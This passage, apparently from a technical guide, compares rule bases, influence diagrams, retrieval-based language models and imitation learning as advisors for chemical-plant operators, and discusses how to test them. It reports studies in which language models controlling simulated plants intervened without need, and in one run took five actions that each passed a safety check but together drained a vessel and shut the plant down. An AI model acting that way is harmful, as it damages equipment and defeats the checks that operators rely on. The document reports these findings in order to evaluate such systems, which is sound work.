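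The method worked well for normal operation. F. L. Smidth sold the system from 1980, and by the company's account it could usually control a kiln 85 to 90% of the time. The 1980 paper describes the computer as "certainly not any better" than an experienced operator, but able to take over much of the dull routine. Many cement companies later tried controllers based on predictive models, then returned to fuzzy logic, which World Cement's *high level control in cement production* describes as more robust.

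### Where the rules run out

The nine kiln rules can add fuel when the kiln is already too hot. According to UNIDO's paper, a fast drop in torque sometimes means that material in the burning zone has started to melt. If the latest lime result is still OK, the rules respond to the drop by adding fuel. Torque is also a poor guide after the kiln has lost the coating on its lining, until a new coating settles. An experienced operator knows when to ignore torque, but a rule base needs an extra condition for each exception.

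Each added measurement multiplies the number of combinations the rules must cover. Two measurements with three descriptions each give 3² = 9 combinations. Batzias's *Rotary Cement Kiln Control for Reducing NOx Emissions to Atmosphere* uses five descriptions for each of three variables, which gives 5³ = 125. The kiln controller in the 1990 patent read nine measurements, so a complete table with three descriptions of each would hold 3⁹ = 19,683 rules, far more than any expert could state or check.

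F. L. Smidth kept the rule sets short by giving each objective, such as stable running or low fuel use, its own rules and then ranking the objectives. In Jantzen's formula, if an objective is off target by e, on a scale from −1 to 1, the program multiplies the actions of lower-ranked objectives by 1 − |e|. When the kiln is 0.7 away from stable, the fuel-saving rules act at 0.3 of their strength. If clinker quality also ranks above fuel use and is off by 0.5, they act at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. This weighting makes the rules harder to maintain, because an engineer who adjusts the definition of "stable" also changes how strongly the fuel-saving rules act.

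Rules also fail outside the situations they were written for. The kiln rules covered steady running, so operators started the kiln by hand and usually switched the controller on once it reached 70 to 100% of normal production. Yet start-up carries a considerable risk of damaging the kiln. When Ostergaard and Gadeberg extended automatic control to start-up, they needed a separate set of rules and about 50% more program lines.

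A short list of rules can still do well at preventing shutdowns. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, gave nine general alarm-response rules control of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a standard test. The rules avoided an emergency shutdown in all 39 runs, but they reached the right diagnosis and kept to it in only 3. In a wider set of runs, they also intervened in 78 of the 135 cases that needed no intervention. An advisor with this record might keep the plant running, but an operator would learn very little from it about what was wrong.

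### A diagram of causes and costs

Rules are awkward when the evidence fits more than one fault. An influence diagram is designed for this kind of uncertainty. It consists of nodes joined by arrows. A chance node stands for something uncertain, such as the fault or the tank pressure, and holds a table of probabilities for its possible states, given the states of the nodes that point to it. A decision node lists the actions available, and a utility node gives the value or cost of each outcome. The program then calculates the expected utility (EU) of each action a:

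EU(a) = Σ P(h | evidence) × U(a, h)

Here h is a possible situation, P is its probability given the readings, and U is the value of taking action a in that situation. The program recommends the action with the highest expected utility. If all the values are costs, this is the action with the lowest expected cost.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues built their formaldehyde-plant advisor this way and tested it on 48 people, mostly students. Its decision nodes cover whether automatic control is on, which nitrogen supply is in use, and the settings for nitrogen flow and pump power. Its probabilities come mostly from physics. To fill in the pressure table, they generated 25 values in each interval of nitrogen mass and gas volume, calculated the pressures from the gas law, and counted how many fell into each pressure interval. Experts still have to supply what the equations can't, such as the list of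 faults and the cost of each outcome. In a diagram of Mara's column, "heavy rain" could be a node that the operator sets by hand.

This kind of model is fairly easy to check. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe the 298 in their pressure formula as degrees Celsius and the 28 as the molecular mass of methanol, but the temperature is in kelvin and 28 is the molecular mass of nitrogen. The numbers are right, so the calculated pressures should be too, but anyone who remembers some chemistry can spot the wrong labels and ask about them.

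In the tank upset, automatic control reads "on" but the nitrogen flow is very low. To illustrate how the advisor finds the fault, suppose (with invented numbers) that automatic control is on 95% of the time and the flow is very low 2% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would occur together 1.9% of the time. In the model, they occur together only 0.1% of the time, because automatic control normally keeps the nitrogen flowing. The ratio of the first figure to the second is 19. The conflict score is the logarithm of this ratio, so it is positive and the advisor flags a conflict.

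The next case assumes a failed valve, which happens one time in 1,000. The three facts would coincide by chance 0.0019% of the time, but the model gives a probability of about 0.086%, because a failed valve usually means low flow. The ratio drops to 0.02, so the score turns negative and the conflict disappears. With the fault set to "valve failed", manual control at 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour has the highest expected utility. The diagram works in intervals, so the advisor needs its second program, a reinforcement-learning agent, to narrow this range to 5.6.

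The low flow could also mean that the nitrogen source has failed, in which case adjusting the valve is useless. Another invented example gives each combination a cost:

| | Valve failed | Source failed |
|---|---|---|
| Set the flow by hand | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to the backup supply | 10 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the source has failed, manual flow has an expected cost of 50p and the backup has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), so the backup is the better choice when p is above 1/6. At p = 0.2, a failed valve is four times as likely as a failed source, but the advisor should still recommend the backup because its expected cost is 8, compared with 10 for manual flow. An operator who sees only "probable cause: valve" next to "switch to backup" may well think the advisor has made a mistake, so the screen should show both faults and their costs.

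The formaldehyde advisor settles on one fault, picks the best action for it, and checks again ten seconds later, rather than weighing the two faults against each other like this. Its method is simpler to explain but riskier where a wrong first action is hard to undo.

The costs need as much scrutiny as the probabilities. If manual flow during a source failure cost 20 instead of 50, the advisor should wait until the chance of source failure passes one in three. Operators and managers may disagree about that cost, and calculation can't settle the disagreement.

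An influence diagram can also give a high probability to the wrong cause when the real fault isn't in it. If the real problem is a blocked pipe and the diagram lists only the valve and the source, it divides all the probability between those two. Adding "something else" as a third possible cause and "call the supervisor" as an action would help.

Size is the other limit. If five nodes with ten states each point to one node, that node's table needs probabilities for 100,000 combinations. Mietkiewicz and colleagues kept the pressure node's table manageable by having only mass and volume point to that node. They still judged a model of the entire process infeasible within their project, and for the cooling-water fault they built a small diagram covering only that scenario.

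### Language models that look up the answer

With a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write more text, the builder can skip most of the encoding. The builder stores Mara's interview with the plant's procedures and shift logs. In this method, called retrieval, a search program finds the passages most relevant to an operator's question and places them before the question, and the model writes an answer from both. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (2026) presents such a system for asset-management records, with support from the Canadian electricity producer Ontario Power Generation.

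Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, used a common form of retrieval. In one version, they cut engineering handbooks into passages of 1,000 characters, each sharing 200 with the next so that a statement cut off in one passage might appear whole in another. They searched the passages with BM25, a formula that scores each passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. If 10 passages in 1,000 contain "nitrogen" and 400 contain "valve", a match on "nitrogen" gets about five times the weight. Each further mention of a word adds less to the score, so in a passage of average length, ten mentions score only about twice as much as one. The model then receives the four highest-scoring passages.

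This search matches words regardless of their meaning. Hwang and colleagues did not reduce words to their stems, so "flooding" in a question would not match "flooded" in a log entry. Other systems search by similarity of meaning, which helps in such cases.

The researchers chose Gemma 4 31B because it can run on one workstation with no internet connection, and nuclear sites often can't send plant documents to an outside company. They tested it on 697 questions from 14 past papers of the American exam in engineering fundamentals for reactor operators, which has a pass mark of 80%. On its own, the model scored 52%. Retrieval raised this to between 62% and 65%, but it still failed every paper. Extra training on 3,577 practice questions with worked explanations raised its score to 76% without retrieval and just under 80% with it, and it then passed 8 of the 14 papers.

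In this test, training the model on the subject helped more than giving it the relevant pages. A larger model would probably score higher. But the exam leaves out plant-specific rules and emergency procedures, which matter most to operators during an upset, so even a perfect score would not qualify a model to advise them.

Tests on operating tasks are more informative. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a small demonstration in which GPT-4o guided a start-up in 5% steps with 30-second pauses, and asked for more information when the situation was ambiguous. One scenario can't show how often it would get this right. Two studies from 2026 let language models operate simulated plants themselves, with no operator to catch mistakes.

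In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated a reactor and a distillation column with 20 fault scenarios, 18 of which stopped the plant if nobody intervened. Their software retrieved information from a map of the plant by following links from a suspected fault to the related equipment, alarms and permitted actions. Three of the four AI models cut the number of stops from 18 to between five and eight when they acted only on new events. In the easiest successes, the models noticed that a pump had failed and started its spare, which a short rule could probably also do.

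Plausible advice can also make a fault worse. When a drum that collects liquid from the column began to leak, one model lowered the drum's target level. This drew out more liquid, and the plant stopped after about 23 minutes instead of 46. Vyas and Mercangöz also gave the models more to read, including an operating manual, in six scenarios that had gone badly, but this did not reliably help. In several trials the models kept recommending pumping more liquid from a drum that was already draining, even though they had the relevant information.

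Asking a model to review its own advice was not a dependable safeguard either. In a version where the model could act every five minutes, self-review raised the number of stops from 9 to 11. Fixed rules that checked the evidence, the model's authority to act and the required procedure steps cut it to 5. With these rules, the weakest model went from 13 stops to 7, while two of the more capable models did not improve. Each combination ran only once per scenario, so small differences may be chance. Vyas and Mercangöz also paused the simulated plant while the software worked, so the results do not account for decision time. The slowest set-ups averaged more than six minutes per decision, which would often be too slow to be useful in a real upset.

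Alhazmi's study gives the best evidence that language models can diagnose plant disturbances. The main model, Claude Sonnet-5, and the nine rules both avoided every shutdown, but the model reached the correct diagnosis and kept to it in 22 of 39 runs, against 3 for the rules. Its first diagnosis was right in only 10 runs, so an operator would often have seen the diagnosis change. These results are probably optimistic, because the models could consult a simulation that included the plant's exact state and the disturbance in progress.

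The models also intervened too often. Across four set-ups, they acted in 40 of 60 runs where the plant would have recovered on its own. In one of these runs, a model took five actions that each passed a safety check but together drained a vessel and shut the plant down. An advisor that behaved this way would keep interrupting operators with unnecessary changes, and occasionally one would do harm.

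The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of model. In one of Alhazmi's scenarios, the model received the target and measured compositions as separate numbers and left the product 13.6 percentage points off target. When Alhazmi added the difference between the two numbers to the input, the same model reduced the error to 0.2 points. Mara's interview could guide the choice of inputs, because the software should calculate the cues she mentions and show them to the model.

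None of these tests covered out-of-date documents, because the handbooks were a fixed set and the simulated plants had no old procedures. Suppose a plant replaces its backup nitrogen supply with one that needs a valve opened by hand before it will start, but the old procedure stays in the document store. BM25 doesn't use revision dates, so if the old version mentions "backup" more often, it may rank first. The model then writes a clear answer that cites a real plant procedure but leaves out the new valve. Checking the answer against its source wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two agree.

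Shift logs and interviews are harder to keep current because they have no revision numbers. Mara's assumption that the tank for impure product has room on weeknights stops being true when the plant changes its shipping schedule, but her interview remains in the store. A builder can reduce the risk of outdated answers by removing old procedures from the search, linking every interview to the equipment it describes, and showing the source and its date beside each answer. Someone must then review the linked passages whenever that equipment changes.

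### Choosing and combining the methods

| | Checking the advice | Situations covered | Keeping it correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Experts can read each rule, but the combined effect is harder to predict | Those the authors foresaw | Each exception adds conditions and may affect other rules |
| Influence diagram | Engineers can trace advice to probabilities and costs | Listed faults in the part of the plant it models, even when the evidence is unclear | New equipment or faults need new tables and costs |
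| Language model with retrieval | Operators can read the source, but not how the model got from it to the advice | Almost any question, including those it can't answer well | Documents are easy to replace, but old ones are easy to miss |

Rules work well for Mara's flooding column because it involves a few clear cues and she can say when each response stops applying. An influence diagram works well for the nitrogen tank because two faults look alike at first but call for different actions. A language model is most useful for finding a procedure or a similar past event when the operator has time to read the source.

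Sales material tends to make checking an advisor's reasoning sound easier than it is. For example, Beyond Limits promises operators a "fully auditable reasoning trail" in *Cognitive AI for Refinery Operations* (2020), but gives no test results. Such a trail is useful if each step refers to a rule, a reading or a cost that someone at the plant can check. When a language model explains its advice, the explanation is more text from the same model, and it can be just as fluent and wrong.

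These methods can also be combined. A language model can draft rules from an interview, as Honeywell's does from written procedures, and experts can correct the draft months before anyone needs it. The advisor then uses the checked rules during an upset. Unlike a language model, it can't respond to situations the rules don't cover, but most plants should accept that limit in an emergency.

Whichever method a plant chooses, operators will usually be the first to notice when the advice no longer fits. Jantzen warns that technically good projects may fail if the system's users have no part in building it and come to see it as a threat. Such operators have little reason to report a bad rule and may stop looking at the screen.

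## Building an advisor from records of what operators did

A builder can also train an advisor on the plant's records, with few or no interviews. The DCS sends its readings to a historian, a database that may hold years of them. The historian usually also holds an audit trail, which logs each setpoint an operator changed and each valve or pump they operated. These records show what operators did, which may differ from what they say they do. Most of the difficulties with this approach arise because the records don't include the operators' reasons.

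### From a log to training examples

A training example consists of the plant's state, the operator's action, and the plant's state some time later. Mara's night with the flooding column gives three such examples.

| State | Action | Later state |
|---|---|---|
| 02:14, pressure slipping | Slow the fans | 02:20, bottom level low, pressure difference rising |
| 02:20, bottom level low, pressure difference rising | Cut the steam | 02:28, pressure difference still rising, tray temperatures erratic |
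| 02:28, pressure difference still rising, tray temperatures erratic | Cut the feed and divert the product | 02:50, column back to normal |

A model that copies Mara needs only the first two columns. The builder also needs the third column to predict what an action will do or to look for better actions than hers.

Real records don't come divided up like this. *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, by Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues, describes how ABB's researchers divided up six months of data from a medium-sized power plant. The plant's historian stored 8,000 signals and took in about 80 million events a year, or two to three every second.

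Their software first groups operator actions that occur close together and treats each group as one intervention. The grouping depends on the longest gap allowed between actions. Mara's three actions count as one intervention if the limit is ten minutes, but as three unrelated ones if it is five. The software then looks for the trigger by comparing signals just before the intervention with their usual averages. Schmidt and colleagues limited this comparison to signals involved in the intervention, which could leave out the pressure difference that Mara watched closely but never adjusted.

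Finally, the software groups similar interventions, and a separate tool turns each group into a step-by-step guide, such as one for handling the burner in a waste incinerator. An expert checks the guide before operators see it. Engineers can shorten it by filtering out steps that operators rarely took, but this is risky because a rare step may be either a bad habit or what the best operator does in the worst alarm floods, and its frequency doesn't show which. The expert should also see the deleted steps, with the names of the people who took them and how each upset ended. In *Extraction and Graphical Representation of Operator Responses to Multivariate Alarms*, Hu, Al-Dabbagh and colleagues mined similar workflows from alarm and event logs, which most modern plants already keep.

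ABB's Augmented Operator also uses the third column. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues tested it with data from Draugen, a Norwegian oil platform, where operators wanted to know what would happen if they changed the speed of a pump that injects water into the reservoir. A neural network predicted the effect ten minutes ahead on the signals that can shut equipment down. An ordinary process simulator could make the same prediction, but it often runs only five to ten times faster than the real process. If the process takes an hour to settle, the operator waits 6 to 12 minutes for each prediction, which is too long to compare several options. Tan and colleagues report a successful run but give no figures for the network's accuracy.

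### What the records leave out

Operators often act on information that isn't in the plant's records, but Schmidt and colleagues assume that a recorded plant state triggers every intervention. A field operator might phone to say that a pump seal is leaking, somebody might smell solvent near the tanks, or the supervisor might ask for a lower rate because a ship is late. The historian then contains an action with no visible cause, and a model trained on it will either treat the action as noise or link it to a signal that happened to change at the same time. Some actions are also missing from the records. If a field operator opens a hand valve, the plant's state changes but the audit trail contains no action.

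Periods when the operator does nothing are the hardest to learn from. Suppose the builder makes one training example for each minute of a 12-hour shift, in which the operator makes 30 changes. The other 690 of the 720 examples are labeled "no action", so a model that always recommended doing nothing would agree with the operator 96% of the time. Operators also do nothing for very different reasons. Between 02:20 and 02:28, Mara was waiting to see whether the first steam cut would work. The log would look the same if she had been on the phone or had not noticed that the pressure difference was still rising.

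A plant can start filling these gaps well before it buys anything. The control screen can show a short list of reasons whenever an operator makes a manual change, and include a button for "watching, no change yet". Operators will ignore this if it takes more than a few seconds, and nobody should expect them to use it during an upset. Even a partial record of reasons would help the builder find interventions that can't be explained from the instrument readings, and interview people about them.

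### How a copy can beat the person it copies

Despite these gaps, a model of a person's decisions can beat the person by being more consistent, as Goldberg's formulas did with clinicians. Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, applied the idea to production and staffing plans. He derived decision rules from managers' own past decisions instead of from a model of costs, and tried them on half a dozen cases. Remus, in *Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory*, writes that the theory assumes the decisions repeat, the environment is stable, and the manager's average rule is unbiased. If so, the manager's only fault is inconsistency, which a model that always applies the average rule avoids. *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* tested this at an electronics firm, where the average rule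 did well when the manager knew little about future sales.

Psychologists called the same method bootstrapping. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, traces it to Henry Wallace, who suggested in 1923 that linear models could show what a corn judge was thinking. A linear model multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes compared people with linear models of themselves in five studies, and the models predicted more accurately in all five. When students at Illinois predicted other students' grades, for example, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, compared with 0.50 for the models of them.

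A formula that weighted all the information equally reached 0.60, and equal weights also beat the copies in the other four studies. Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look at but bad at combining it. In one of his examples, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features they had noted did. A builder who accepts this conclusion would spend more time asking Mara which readings matter than working out how she weighs them.

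Simple weights work only when an increase in a reading always shifts the decision in the same direction, which isn't always true in a plant. A column can be too hot or too cool, so the builder has to enter the distance from the right temperature instead of the temperature itself. Mara's response to a low bottom level is harder to capture because it depends on the pressure difference, and no fixed weight on the level can express that dependence.

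### When the copy loses

The lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work, gives the conditions under which a linear copy beats its expert. Suppose that before each laboratory test, Mara estimates how much impurity it will find. An analyst fits two linear formulas to the same recorded readings, one to predict the laboratory's result and one to predict Mara's estimate. Her accuracy, the correlation between her estimates and the results, is then:

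accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

| Term | Definition | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|
| Re | Correlation between the first formula's predictions and the real results | How predictable the impurity is from the recorded readings |
| Rs | Correlation between the second formula's predictions and Mara's estimates | How closely she sticks to one linear rule |
| G | Correlation between the two formulas' predictions | How well her rule matches the best one |
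| C | Correlation between the errors of the two formulas | Whether she departs from her rule in the right direction |

The copy is the second formula used in Mara's place. It always follows its own rule, so Rs becomes 1 and the second half of the equation becomes zero, which leaves the copy with a score of G·Re.

If Re is 0.8, Rs is 0.7 and G is 0.95, the copy scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If C is 0, Mara's departures from her rule are just noise, and she scores 0.76 × 0.7, or 0.53. If C is 0.4, the second half adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.71, about 0.17, and she reaches 0.70. She matches the copy when C is about 0.53 and beats it when C is 0.6, with a score of 0.79.

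So an Rs of 0.7 could mean that Mara is erratic. It could also mean that she uses information that isn't in the formula, such as a field operator's report that the feed has turned cloudy, or that she combines the readings in a way no linear formula can. A more flexible model could learn how she combines the readings, but no model trained on the historian's data could learn about the cloudy feed.

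The evidence suggests that experts often know something their linear copies miss. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) pooled 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. The copies were more accurate than the people on average (0.64 against 0.55), but C, the measure of this extra knowledge, averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. C was also higher where people had to find the information themselves (0.13) than where the experimenter gave it to them (0.03). In *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), the copies did better than the people in 42 of 52 tasks, but the average gain was only 0.07. For experts it was 0.03, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so there may be no gain.

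Copies probably have less of an advantage in a control room than these averages imply. Most of Kaufmann and Wittmann's judges worked from written profiles, which gave them the same information as the formula, and the analysis excluded studies in which people got feedback. Panel operators are experts who seek out their own information and see the results, and Karelaia and Hogarth found that the copy's advantage is smaller under each of those conditions. Copying a plant's best operators may therefore not improve on their judgement, although Camerer (1981) concluded in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that copying improves judgement slightly under almost any realistic conditions, even where nobody has recorded the outcomes.

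To estimate C, a plant can ask operators to write down their estimate before each laboratory result for a few months, then fit the two formulas and check whether the operators' departures from their own rule predicted the result. If they did, the largest departures are worth asking the operators about, because each may come from a cue that the plant could start recording.

Plant records also come from many people, and copying a group can work better than copying one member. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on records of chess games, and it sometimes outplayed every player whose games it had learned from. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed why by training a language model on text about invented facts from 100 simulated experts. Each expert was correct on only 20% of the facts, but the model answered more than 80%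 of questions correctly. For any question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the most common answer was usually right.

This requires the experts to make different mistakes. A control room offers few possible actions, so wrong choices often coincide, and operators who learned from the same veteran share that person's errors. If most crews wrongly respond to a low level by closing the outlet valve, the model will too. Abreu and colleagues describe how a group can also outperform its individual members if people contribute mostly where they are competent. A plant could arrange this by training the model on each operator's records only for the upsets that operator handles well.

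### Copying a sequence of actions

The lens model covers single judgements, but handling an upset takes a series of actions, each of which changes the state that the next one has to deal with. Behavioural cloning trains a model to reproduce the action a person took in each recorded situation. A prominent early demonstration used a flight simulator. In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) logged what pilots saw and did, derived a decision tree from the log, and used the tree to fly the simulated plane. According to *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples*, three people flew a simulated Cessna along the same route thirty times each. The program then built a separate set of rules for each pilot and each of the four controls: elevators, ailerons, thrust and flaps.

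Sammut's co-author Donald Michie and other researchers noticed that some of these clones flew more smoothly than their pilots, which they called the clean-up effect. As in Bowman's idea, the learning program keeps the pilot's usual response and drops the lapses. But the clones' rules were often long and hard to understand, and the clones could fail when conditions changed.

They fail because a copy learns from the states its expert visited. Suppose a copy of Mara chooses the wrong action once in 1,000 steps when the builder tests it on her records. Over 100 steps, that suggests 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 mistakes. But the first mistake may take the column into a state that Mara never let it reach, where the copy has no examples and may get every remaining step wrong. There are 100 chances for the first mistake, and each could lead to as many as 100 more, so the expected number can be as high as 100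 × 0.001 × 100 = 10. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) established the general limit, which is the error rate times the square of the number of steps. This is the worst case, and many processes drift back to normal by themselves, but some problems do get this bad.

An operator who rejects a bad recommendation can bring the column back to familiar states, which gives some protection against the advisor's errors. This protection disappears if the operator follows every recommendation.

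The calculation treats each action as right or wrong, which suits a decision such as starting a pump. But a steam flow can take any value, so a copy's setting is nearly always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that in such cases a copy's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away on their own. The proof covers copies that give one answer for each state and change it smoothly as the state changes. In a simulated system they designed to be hard, leaving the controls alone eventually worked better than any copy they trained.

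Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that simple copying works if the expert's records cover a wide enough spread of states. A good operator's records lack that spread because the operator holds the column in a narrow range. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies deliberately collecting more varied data and having the copy commit to several actions at once. An advisor that committed to several actions might recommend a whole staged steam cut without reconsidering after each stage, which would be hard to defend in a fast upset.

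### Why feed cuts seem to cause floods

Predicting the effect of an action from plant records has a different problem, confounding, in which something that affects the outcome also affects the choice of action. Operators cut the feed when they see flooding coming, so feed cuts come before floods, and a naive model learns that cutting the feed causes them. In this invented example, the records cover 1,000 hours.

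| | Feed cut | Feed not cut |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with warning signs | 32 floods in 80 hours (40%) | 16 floods in 20 hours (80%) |
| Hours without | No cuts | 9 floods in 900 hours (1%) |
| All hours | 32 floods in 80 hours (40%) | 25 floods in 920 hours (3%) |

A model trained on only the bottom row would estimate that a feed cut makes a flood about 15 times as likely. The top row compares hours that were equally worrying, and in those hours the cut halves the risk. If the historian recorded the warning sign, such as a rising pressure difference, the model can make the top row's comparison. If the sign was a phone call from the field, the records contain only the bottom row, and more data of the same kind won't help.

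An advisor that only copies operators avoids this mistake, because it would learn to cut the feed when the warning signs appear. The mistake is a danger for tools that predict the effects of actions. An operator who tested a feed cut in a badly trained what-if tool would see a forecast of flooding and might leave the feed on.

Imubit, which sells AI control for plants, concedes in *Five ways industrial AI learns from expert operators* that "patterns alone are correlations" and says a model must also capture cause and effect. Tan and colleagues start from a diagram of how the equipment connects, then test each suspected link with transfer entropy, a measure of how much one signal's past helps predict another's future. This should remove many accidental links. But the link from feed cuts to floods would probably pass, since the feed pipe does lead to the column and cuts do come before floods.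 A buyer therefore needs to check any claim that a model captures cause and effect, and can ask the vendor to show what the model predicts for a feed cut or any other action whose effect every operator knows.

### Correcting a model trained on records

The most direct remedy for compounding errors is to ask the expert what to do in the states the copy reaches. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) do this with a method called DAgger. They let the copy act, record the states it reaches, add the expert's answers for those states to the training data, and train again. After enough rounds, mistakes grow in proportion to the number of steps rather than its square, provided the expert could recover quickly from any single wrong action. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing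 Super Mario Bros.

A plant would do this in a simulator, because a half-trained copy could flood a real column. A four-hour exercise with one decision a minute produces 240 questions for the expert. To save the expert's time, the builder should ask only about the states that differ most from those in the records. Once the advisor is in use, operators' reasons for rejecting its advice can supply further corrections.

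A program can also learn without an expert, by trial and error in the simulator (reinforcement learning), as the formaldehyde advisor's second program did. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) used this method on a model of a vinyl acetate plant, and the trained program recovered from a fault in the feed pressure much faster than standard controllers did. Trial and error also removes confounding, because the program cuts the feed in quiet hours as well as worrying ones. But the program also learns the simulator's errors. If the simulated column drains faster than the real one, the program will cut the steam too late.

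Offline reinforcement learning needs no simulator because it learns from a fixed set of records. It scores each action by what followed, so it can favour the operators whose actions turned out well, and most versions avoid actions that rarely appear in the data. But the records don't show what would have happened if an operator had acted differently, so the feed-cut problem remains. The proof by Simchowitz and colleagues also applies to offline reinforcement learning when the records show only an expert's behaviour.

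A builder can use known physics to narrow the options further, by rejecting any forecast in which more material leaves the column than enters it and any advice that would exceed a pump's capacity. These checks catch absurd advice, but advice to cut steam by the wrong amount may still pass all of them.

Evonik's COMPAS uses models trained on a simulation. Evonik explained in November 2026 that its engineers first built a conventional simulation from physical laws and measured material properties, then checked it against real operating data. The models trained on it give operators a recommendation within seconds, while the full calculation could take hours. One use is separating 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from molecules so similar that the process uses a lot of energy. Along with the 6% cut in steam, Evonik reports that carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than 8.8%, and it expects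 long-term savings of 9 to 18%. The results are encouraging, but Evonik doesn't say what period it compared them with or whether the raw material was similar in both periods.

Imubit also starts from a model of the unit, but learns it from the plant's history, guided by physical principles. The vendor reports 20 to 30% less variability on a cement kiln but doesn't state the baseline. The software adjusted the process directly, so the figure doesn't show how it would perform as an advisor.

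### Copying the expert or improving on them

Operators of plants like Evonik's often use more steam than necessary so that the product always meets its specification. An advisor that copied them would recommend the same safety margin on every shift. COMPAS looks for the operating point that meets the specification with the least energy. Copying would find that point only if some operator already ran the plant there.

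Optimising needs a goal that someone can write down and measure, and a model that is accurate at the optimum. Steam per tonne of 1-butene at a fixed purity is easy to write down and measure. "Get through the night without damaging the column" isn't, because it involves equipment wear, the next shift's workload and the risk of a flare, and nobody has agreed prices for all of these. An experienced operator balances them without writing them down, and an advisor that copies the operator keeps some of that balance, whereas an optimiser doesn't account for anything its builder leaves out of the goal.

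An operator may also keep a margin for a reason that isn't in the model. Mara might use extra steam because the analyser reads low in cold weather. The builder should ask her why before letting an optimiser remove the margin, then either add the reason to the model or fix the analyser.

A plant can choose between copying operators and optimising separately for each decision. Optimisation suits steady running with a measurable cost, especially where a validated simulation exists. Copying is the safer starting point for upsets that good operators handle often, with corrections from a simulator for states the records don't cover. An optimiser can also work within limits taken from experts, such as never recommending a steam rate below the lowest that any experienced operator has held successfully for a full shift. This gives up some savings at first, but engineers can widen the limits as results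 come in.

An optimiser will sometimes recommend something that no colleague would, and an operator can't judge such advice by asking what a colleague would do. The screen should therefore show the predicted saving and the limit that the recommended action would come closest to, so that the operator can check them.

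## Testing the advisor against experts

Advice that no expert would give is hard to test because testers usually score an advisor by how often experts agree with it. A recommendation that would have saved steam counts as an error if no expert thought of it. Before running any test, a plant therefore has to choose a reference standard, which is the answer testers compare each recommendation with.

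The tests then become slower and more realistic. Testers try the advisor on past cases, have experts review its advice without knowing the source, and let it handle upsets in a simulator. Finally, they run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data but operators can't see its output. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a similar order for systems that learn by trial and error, though without the expert review.

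All four stages test the advisor alone, before any tests with operators using it. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by the builders of an early medical advisor, gives a good reason for testing in this order. If testers already know the advice is good, a disappointing result with users must have another cause, such as the way the screen presents it.

### Three reference standards

Agreement with one expert, or with the crew on shift, is the easiest standard to apply because the answers are already in the records, but it rewards an advisor for copying mistakes. Suppose a low-level alarm sounded in 100 past floods of Mara's column. The crews cut the steam in 60 of them and wrongly closed the outlet valve in the other 40. An advisor that reproduced every crew's action would score 100%, while one that correctly recommended cutting the steam every time would score 60%.

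A panel's verdict depends less on any one person's habits. Its members should come from other sites, and none of them should have supplied the interviews or records used to build the advisor. All of them could still be wrong. The medical team accepted this risk and counted its program as correct whenever the program agreed with the experts, even if both later turned out to be wrong.

Panels also need a way to handle disagreement. For *PHMForge* (2026), a set of test problems about equipment health, two industrial experts rated the same 30 scenarios and differed by two or more points on 7 of them. Each expert reread those scenarios knowing the other's score, and if they still disagreed, they discussed the scenario with a third person. The researchers then revised the scenario or dropped it. A plant should be slower to drop such cases and should score them separately, because operators may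 most want advice where experts disagree.

Records of plant outcomes, such as whether the unit shut down, show only what followed the action somebody took, even though outcomes seem more objective. Alhazmi tried five fixed responses on the same 64 simulated upsets, which isn't possible in a real plant. In the 11 upsets where the feed composition changed, the plant kept running only once without intervention, and cutting production by 25% did no better. Switching on extra automatic control of the reactant mix kept it running in all 11. If a real crew had cut production, the records would show the shutdown that followed, but not that the extra control would have prevented it.

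Outcomes can also make advice look better or worse than it is. When Alhazmi varied the cooling, all five responses kept the plant running, including doing nothing, so recommending any of them would have looked right. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, none of the single actions Vyas and Mercangöz tried could save the plant, so an advisor limited to those actions would fail all four, however good it was.

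Simulated outcomes are the best standard where a plant has a trusted simulator, and an expert panel is better for decisions with competing goals. Agreement with one expert is mainly useful for finding faults during development.

### Past cases

Past cases take little effort to use, so testers can use many of them. The cases should come from upsets that the builders never used, and testers should keep all the readings from an upset together. If they split the records at random, one of two almost identical readings, such as those at 02:20 and 02:21 of the same flood, could end up in the training data and the other in the test.

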